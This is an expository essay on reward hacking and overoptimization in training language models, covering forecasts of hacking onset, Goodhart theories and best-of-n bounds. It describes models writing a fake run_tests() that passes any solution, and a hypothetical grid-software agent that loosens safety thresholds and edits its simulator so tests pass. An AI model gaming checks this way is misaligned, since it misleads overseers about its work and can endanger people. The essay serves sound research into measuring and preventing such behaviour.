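Before paying for a training run, a developer would ideally know when reward hacking will begin. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models with reinforcement learning, argues in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) that hacking depends on training dynamics as well as on flaws in the reward. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) used this idea to forecast reward hacking.

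Deng and colleagues trained models on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The prompts told the model that a function called run_tests() would check its solution, but didn't include the function. A model can earn full reward by writing its own version that accepts any solution. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers involve hacking. That step can come before or after the peak in quality.

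In these experiments, models that hacked more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach onset, and repeated runs with the same settings reached onset at different times. The starting rate of hacking is therefore not enough by itself to predict onset, even when the loophole can always earn full reward, although it mattered in Lyu and colleagues' work with language-model judges.

Chance matters most while hacking is rare, because training can only reinforce a hack that has been sampled. If one answer in 1,000 is a hack, a batch of 256 answers has a 23% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 1,024 has a 64% chance. This helps explain why sampling more answers per problem could make overoptimization start earlier, even though it usually makes training more reliable.

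SimHack simulates this process without running the language model. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that an answer will be correct, a hack or something else. It estimates the initial probabilities from the untrained policy's answers, then repeats two operations. First it draws a batch of outcomes from the current probabilities, following the planned order of problems and number of answers. Then it updates the probabilities on every problem, giving more weight to outcomes that earned more reward than others on the same problem. Leaving out a term that smooths the updates over time, the rule is

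new Δ = (1 + ηA)Δ + ηb

Here Δ is the change since the start in the log odds of correct answers or of hacks, and η is the learning rate. The terms A and b depend on the batch. A strengthens or weakens earlier changes, and b adds new ones, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. The researchers fit the parameters behind A and b to records of real training runs. They run the simulation 100 times for each new training plan, which gives a range of possible onsets.

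In their main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training plans. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Estimating the median from five real runs of the larger model was less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onset varies so much from run to run.

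One of the eight plans, which used a lower learning rate, probably makes both methods look more accurate than they are. Both had an error of exactly zero on it, probably because hacking never reached 50%, in which case the researchers recorded the last training step as the onset. Without that plan, the average errors are 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the five real runs, so the simulator is still more accurate.

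The ten small runs took about as much computing time as three runs of the larger model, so the method saves computing time only when a developer wants to compare several plans. The developer also has to know which hacks to look for. The researchers had to label hacks in the reference runs, and to test a second loophole, which let models hard-code the answers to visible examples, they fitted the simulator to new runs with that loophole. The forecast would therefore leave out any form of exploitation that appears only in the larger model.

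In two models from one family, less than a factor of seven apart in size and trained on the same pool of problems, hacking spread during training similarly enough that the smaller model could be used to predict the larger one. The simulator still needed the larger model's own starting probabilities, so the result doesn't establish whether larger models generally start hacking sooner.

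## Theories of why quality peaks and what a better proxy changes

Experiments can show that a better proxy moved the quality peak in one setup, but not whether it would keep moving the peak under much stronger optimization. That depends on the kind of error the proxy makes. Some errors never cause quality to decline, some cause a decline that a better proxy delays, and some eventually return quality to the starting policy's level, however late the decline begins.

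### Independent noise

In the simplest model, the proxy score P is the gold reward X plus noise Z that has nothing to do with X. Suppose X and Z are Gaussian with mean zero, and choose a number c so that X − cP is uncorrelated with P:

Cov(X − cP, P) = Var(X) − c(Var(X) + Var(Z)) = 0

For Gaussian quantities like these, no correlation means independence. Knowing P therefore gives no information about X − cP, whose average stays at zero, and the expected gold reward at a given proxy score is cP:

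E[X | P] = P × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Gao and colleagues prove this formula and show that it still holds approximately when the noise isn't Gaussian but stays within a narrow range.

Suppose the gold reward and the noise both have a variance of 1, so the slope is 0.5. The best of 1,000 answers scores about 3.24 standard deviations above average, which gives a proxy score of 4.58 and an expected gold reward of 2.29. If a better proxy cuts the noise variance to 0.25, the slope rises to 0.8. The expected gold reward then rises to 2.90, even though the winning proxy score falls to 3.62. A perfect proxy would give an expected gold reward of 3.24.

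The slope is positive however noisy the proxy is, so more optimization always increases gold reward. A better proxy multiplies the gain by the same factor at every n. In terms of the fitted laws, alpha would grow with proxy size and beta would be zero. In the 2022 reinforcement learning runs, by contrast, one alpha fitted proxies of every size and only beta changed.

The decline needs another explanation, and Gao and colleagues look for one among the four types of Goodhart effect that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2018. Selecting for noise is the regressional type. In the extremal type, optimization reaches answers unlike those the proxy learned from, and the earlier relation between score and quality no longer holds. In the causal type, the proxy rewards a feature that accompanies quality without producing it, which would look much like noise in these experiments. The adversarial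 type requires a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues expect the extremal type to account for most of the decline, and so for most of beta.

### Answers unlike the training data

Length is their example. A proxy that has learned to reward longer answers goes on doing so after the extra words have stopped helping.

A small calculation shows how this could produce the best-of-n law. Let s be the proxy score in standard deviations from the starting policy's average, and suppose that s is Gaussian and that answers with score s have an average gold reward of

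as − b(s² − 1)

The first term is the ordinary relation between score and quality, and the second bends it downwards at high scores. The ideal policy under a KL penalty shifts the whole distribution of s upwards by some amount m, at a cost of m²/2 nats. Its average gold reward is am − bm². With d for the square root of the KL divergence, m = d√2, and the gold reward is

R = d(a√2 − 2bd)

This has the same form as the best-of-n law, with alpha = a√2 and beta = 2b. Noise lowers a, while the proxy's failure on extreme answers determines b. If a larger proxy halves b and leaves a unchanged, the peak occurs at four times the KL divergence and is twice as high, and the rescaled curve keeps its shape. But the extremal explanation doesn't require the relation to bend in this particular way. A larger proxy might instead stay accurate for longer and then fail more suddenly.

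The formula can't hold indefinitely if gold rewards have a limited range. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) use a standard inequality to show that K nats can raise the average reward by at most R_max√(K/2), where R_max is the width of the range. The same inequality limits losses, but the loss in the best-of-n law is proportional to K and eventually exceeds any multiple of √K, so the actual decline must slow down at some point.

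If unfamiliar answers cause the decline, penalizing them should reduce it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested this with best-of-n in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the policy. An answer with a large prediction error is probably unusual, so they subtracted the error from the answer's score. The table gives the share of correct final answers for a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy.

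| Benchmark | Reward model, peak | Reward model, 512 draws | With penalty, peak | With penalty, 512 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, the only benchmark whose prompts the researchers had used to train the small network. This fits the extremal explanation. However, choosing the answer with the smallest penalty and ignoring the reward model gave 80.3% on GSM8K at 512 draws. On the other two benchmarks, this method beat using the penalty and reward model together, with 22.1% on BigBench-Hard. Typical answers may be correct more often, in which case part of the improvement comes from favoring typical answers and not from correcting the proxy.

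### The tail of the error

A proxy can be accurate on average and still make a few very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy score U as true quality V plus an error X and ask how often X is very large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

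When the proxy's error has a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average proxy score while barely diverging from the starting policy. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy could match the starting policy except that, one time in a thousand, it gives an answer with an error above 1,000. This raises the average score by at least about 1. Those answers become a million times more probable, but the policy uses them so rarely that its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most 0.001 × log 1,000,000, or 0.014 nats. With a light tail, where the chance of an error above t is e⁻ᵗ, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 1 nat.

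When the proxy score is heavy-tailed, moving the threshold further out drives the KL divergence needed to reach a given average score towards zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any proxy score and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches that score within the budget. If quality is light-tailed, it can hardly change at such a small divergence, so the policy gains an enormous proxy score and almost no quality. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, and a KL budget does not guarantee against it.

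The proof shows that such policies exist but not that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues think the outcome depends on the course of training. A reward with a maximum, such as a language-model judge's score from 0 to 9, also rules out this mechanism, but overoptimization still occurred in the experiments with such judges.

Light-tailed errors are much less harmful if they are also independent of quality. The ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength λ reweights each answer in proportion to

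exp(U/λ) = exp(V/λ) × exp(X/λ)

Independence means that the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. Quality ends up distributed exactly as if the policy had optimized it directly with the same penalty, and it keeps rising as the penalty weakens. (For this to work at every λ, the tails have to be lighter than exponential, as Gaussian tails are. With an exponential tail, the weights add up to infinity once λ is small enough.)

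Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that returns a random answer with a proxy score above some threshold, when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, average quality returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. Good answers are more likely to qualify at moderate thresholds, but at extreme thresholds almost every answer that qualifies does so because of a huge error, which good and bad answers are equally likely to have.

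Quality can't fall below its starting level in this model, because better answers are never less likely to pass the threshold. A fall below that level therefore suggests that the error depends on quality. Wang saw accuracy collapse with the weakest language-model judges, which fits this explanation, although reinforcement learning can also damage a policy in ways the model doesn't include.

A larger proxy whose errors were smaller but equally heavy-tailed would only delay quality's return to its starting level. If the errors were also light-tailed, and still independent of quality, the decline would disappear. Average error doesn't distinguish these two cases, so accuracy on ordinary comparisons can't either.

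Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked light-tailed on most inputs, though the larger model's scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for short texts that the larger model overrated. A policy that produced the best of these texts 1% of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward, which makes it an inefficient exploit. They didn't compare otherwise similar reward models of different sizes, so whether size changes the tail remains unknown.

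If reward models have light tails, independent errors can't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the decline occurs because error and quality are related, though they allow that OpenAI's models may have had heavier tails. They give an example in which quality is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Answers with quality between −1 and 1 have a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. Numerical integration gives the average quality of the answers whose proxy score is above each threshold.

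| Proxy score above | Average quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.41 |

Without errors, the answers above 4 would have an average quality of more than 4. With them, nearly all the answers above 4 are mediocre ones with a large positive error. At still higher thresholds, average quality rises again and approaches 1, because a mediocre answer close to 1 needs a slightly smaller error to qualify. (The paper gives the limit as 0, which overlooks this effect.)

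### How often the curve can turn

Quality in that example rises, falls and then rises again. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents a theorem under which best-of-n curves would change direction at most once. The theorem assumes that true reward is bounded and that increasing n steadily shifts probability towards answers with higher proxy scores, which is true of best-of-n. The paper lists four possible shapes, distinguished by whether true reward rises or falls with proxy score at each end of the range.

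| Shape as n grows | Lowest proxy scores | Highest proxy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | rising or flat | rising or flat |
| Improvement, then decline | rising | falling |
| Decline, then improvement | falling | rising |
| Steady decline | falling or flat | falling or flat |

The theorem is too general as the paper states it. One counterexample that meets its conditions is a true reward of u − 1.2245u⁴ + 0.5051u¹⁶, where u is an answer's rank by proxy score, from 0 to 1. Under best-of-n, the average of uᵏ is n/(n + k), so the average true reward is 0.285 for a single draw, peaks at 0.315 for n = 2, drops to 0.213 at n = 20 and then climbs towards 0.281 as n grows.

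The result does hold for best-of-n if true reward r(u) turns at most once as the rank rises. Integrating by parts gives the average true reward as

R(n) = r(1) − ∫ r′(u) uⁿ du

and its slope in n as

∫ r′(u) uⁿ log(1/u) du

The slope is a weighted sum of r′, the rate at which true reward changes with rank. As n grows, the weight shifts towards the highest ranks. If r′ is positive up to some rank and negative above it, the slope can change sign at most once, from positive to negative.

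At large n, only the outputs that the proxy ranks highest matter. If true reward falls as proxy rank rises at the very top, quality eventually declines, however narrow that region is. A better proxy removes the decline only if it corrects the ranking at the top. Otherwise it delays the decline and may also change its shape.

Suppose that true reward equals rank, except that a share q of answers at the very top is worthless. Best-of-n then earns

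R(n) = n/(n + 1) × (1 − q)ⁿ⁺¹

which peaks where n(n + 1) is about 1/q. With q at 1%, the peak is at about 10 draws, with a reward of 0.81. A proxy that cuts q to 0.01% moves the peak to about 100 draws, or 2.2 nats further out, and raises it to 0.98. Drawing ten times as many answers as the peak requires leaves 44% of the peak reward with the first proxy and 92% with the second. Per nat, the better proxy has the gentler fall. But at 2.6 times the peak budget, the first proxy keeps 44% of its peak reward and the second only about 5%. The rescaled curves don't coincide here, as they must under the fitted laws.

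*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* includes a similar experiment with 60,000 answers to one prompt. The proxy agreed with the gold reward except among its top-scoring answers, where gold reward fell as the proxy score rose. Gold reward rose and then fell as n grew. The paper also shows how to compute the best n from a single batch of answers with both proxy and gold scores, so a developer with such a batch doesn't have to rely on a general law.

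### The best number of draws

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a best n from the proxy's average error, without assuming how true reward varies with rank. They measure error by ε, the square root of the average squared difference between proxy and true reward on the starting policy's answers. Regret is how far the average true reward falls short of that of a chosen good policy. Leaving out constant factors, they prove that the regret of best-of-n is at most

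A/n + ε√n

once n is large enough. A depends on the range of rewards, on how rarely the starting policy writes the good policy's answers and, weakly, on ε.

The first term reflects the chance that none of the n draws is good enough. The second arises because best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as probable as it is in a single draw, so the average squared error on the chosen answers is at most nε², and the average error is at most ε√n.

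To find the n that minimizes the bound, treat A as fixed and set the derivative to zero:

−A/n² + ε/(2√n) = 0, so n* = (2A/ε)^(2/3)

At this n, the bound is proportional to (Aε²)^(1/3). Since best-of-n costs about log n − 1 nats, the KL divergence is

K* ≈ ⅔ log(2A/ε) − 1

The table shows an invented case with A = 10 and rewards between 0 and 1.

| ε | Best n | KL in nats | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
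| 0.01 | 159 | 4.1 | 0.19 |
| 0.001 | 737 | 5.6 | 0.04 |

Reducing the error tenfold allows about 1.5 more nats and cuts the regret bound by a factor of nearly five. If the squared error were inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, ten times the data would add about 0.8 nats, somewhat less than the 1.2 to 2.3 nats that Aouad and colleagues' √log M theory suggests.

A better proxy shifts this curve along the KL axis without widening it. At x times the best n, the bound is (1/x + 2√x)/3 times its minimum, whatever the value of ε. Drawing ten times too many answers therefore always adds about 2.3 nats of KL and multiplies the bound by 2.1. Under the best-of-n law from 2022, a proxy with a later peak also has a wider one, so the same 2.3 nats of overshoot would lose a smaller share of the peak gain.

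The bound describes the worst case, and a real proxy may peak elsewhere. Huang and colleagues prove that the worst case can happen. For any n beyond a small minimum, some combination of policy, proxy and true reward gives best-of-n a regret of about ε√n, up to logarithmic factors. In these cases, the proxy's errors fall on rare answers that best-of-n finds when n is large. A reward model with the same average error spread evenly would do much less harm.

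Their alternative to best-of-n limits how much more probable any answer can become. It reweights each answer in proportion to how far its proxy score exceeds a cutoff, and gives answers below the cutoff no weight. A setting β (unrelated to the beta of the fitted laws) determines the cutoff. If proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.55 and the highest-scoring answer becomes 4.5 times as probable as before. Drawing more answers makes the procedure more exact but doesn't raise this limit.

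With β set well, regret is at most proportional to ε, whereas the best guarantee for best-of-n is proportional to ε^(2/3). The guarantee also doesn't get worse as n grows. Huang and colleagues note that performance may still drop, but not below the guaranteed level. In their GSM8K experiments, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell, while accuracy under the alternative stayed nearly constant or rose.

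With this method, quality nearly levels off instead of falling indefinitely, even though the proxy is no better. A developer can still cause overoptimization by setting β too low. The regret bound contains a term, ε²/β, that grows without limit as β approaches zero. Yu and colleagues argue that the method is too conservative because it penalizes all kinds of unusual answers alike, including good ones.

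### Agents with many possible outcomes

All of these models concern a policy that writes answers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers capable agents that act in the world and whose reward depends only on the outcome. In one example, a coding agent manages software for an energy grid and is rewarded for fewer outages and more passed simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes increase both the proxy reward and the risk of a severe blackout.

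They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold set between two baselines. The first is the result of acting in complete ignorance. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result of a highly capable agent fully optimizing an arbitrary reward function, which is likely to rearrange the world in ways nobody wanted.

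Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the designer's preferences that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe under full optimization:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(v, w)

v is the safety threshold, and w is the average value of the second baseline plus half its standard deviation. D(v, w) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and w. It roughly reflects the information needed to identify one safe outcome. p is the average chance that a fully informed agent could bring about the most attainable outcome. The factor 1/p arises because a particular safe outcome may be out of reach, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives.

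With v = 0.5 and w = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, a safe proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A preference comparison supplies at most one bit, and the 2020 summarization project collected 64,832 comparisons. Pretraining text also carries information about what people want, so a reward model could contain more information than the comparisons supply.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one gives no information about another. If an outcome for a chatbot is a prompt together with an answer, this would mean that knowing a good answer to one prompt doesn't help with any other prompt, which is clearly too strong an assumption.

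Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a value, with p now the chance of reaching a group. They argue that grouping barely helps, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. This is plausible for narrow groups, but if groups are broad enough that an agent can nearly always reach some outcome in a given group, p is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to a few bits. The bound therefore depends largely on how far human preferences generalize across outcomes, which is an assumption of the theorem.

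It also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and that the agent then optimizes the proxy fully. Marklund and colleagues suggest relaxing either assumption, by updating the objective during use or by limiting optimization. For the second approach, they prove that with any positive amount of information, there is some proxy and some strength of KL penalty with which the agent does better than the harmless baseline. The proof requires only that, among the policies that are best without any information, some sometimes turn out better than others.

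Together, the two theorems describe a peak in performance. With too little information, some optimization can help, but full optimization ends in catastrophe. The theorems don't locate the peak or show how it moves as the proxy improves. Meeting the information bound is necessary for safety but doesn't guarantee it.

### Delay or a change of shape

The theories disagree about what a better proxy does to the curve.

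| Source of the decline | Effect of a better proxy |
|---|---|
| None: independent, light-tailed noise | Larger gain at every budget, with no peak to move |
| Quality bends down smoothly at high scores | Later and higher peak, same shape |
| Independent, heavy-tailed error | Delay if the tail stays heavy, no decline if it becomes light |
| A bad region at the top of the ranking | Delay and a different shape, or no decline if the region disappears |
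| Worst-case errors of a given average size | Delay by a fixed number of nats, same shape after a shift |
| Too little information about a large world | Catastrophe under full optimization until the information passes a bound |

Measuring the average gold reward at each proxy rank, for proxies of several sizes, would separate most of these possibilities for best-of-n, because this relation determines the whole best-of-n curve. If gold reward keeps rising up to the highest ranks, the error behaves like harmless noise. If it drifts back towards the starting average and stays there, the likely cause is a heavy-tailed independent error. If it falls below the starting average, the error must depend on quality. Comparing proxy sizes would then show whether a larger proxy stretches the relation, shifts it or corrects it at the highest ranks.

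Aouad and colleagues generated the right kind of data, about a million answers, but only about 100 of them fall in the top ten-thousandth, the part of the ranking that matters most for strong optimizers. Human ratings of answers sampled from that part would reveal errors that the proxy and gold models share. For reinforcement learning, researchers would also have to repeat the measurement on answers from policies at several KL divergences, since a ranking that is sound for the starting policy's answers may fail for answers from those policies.
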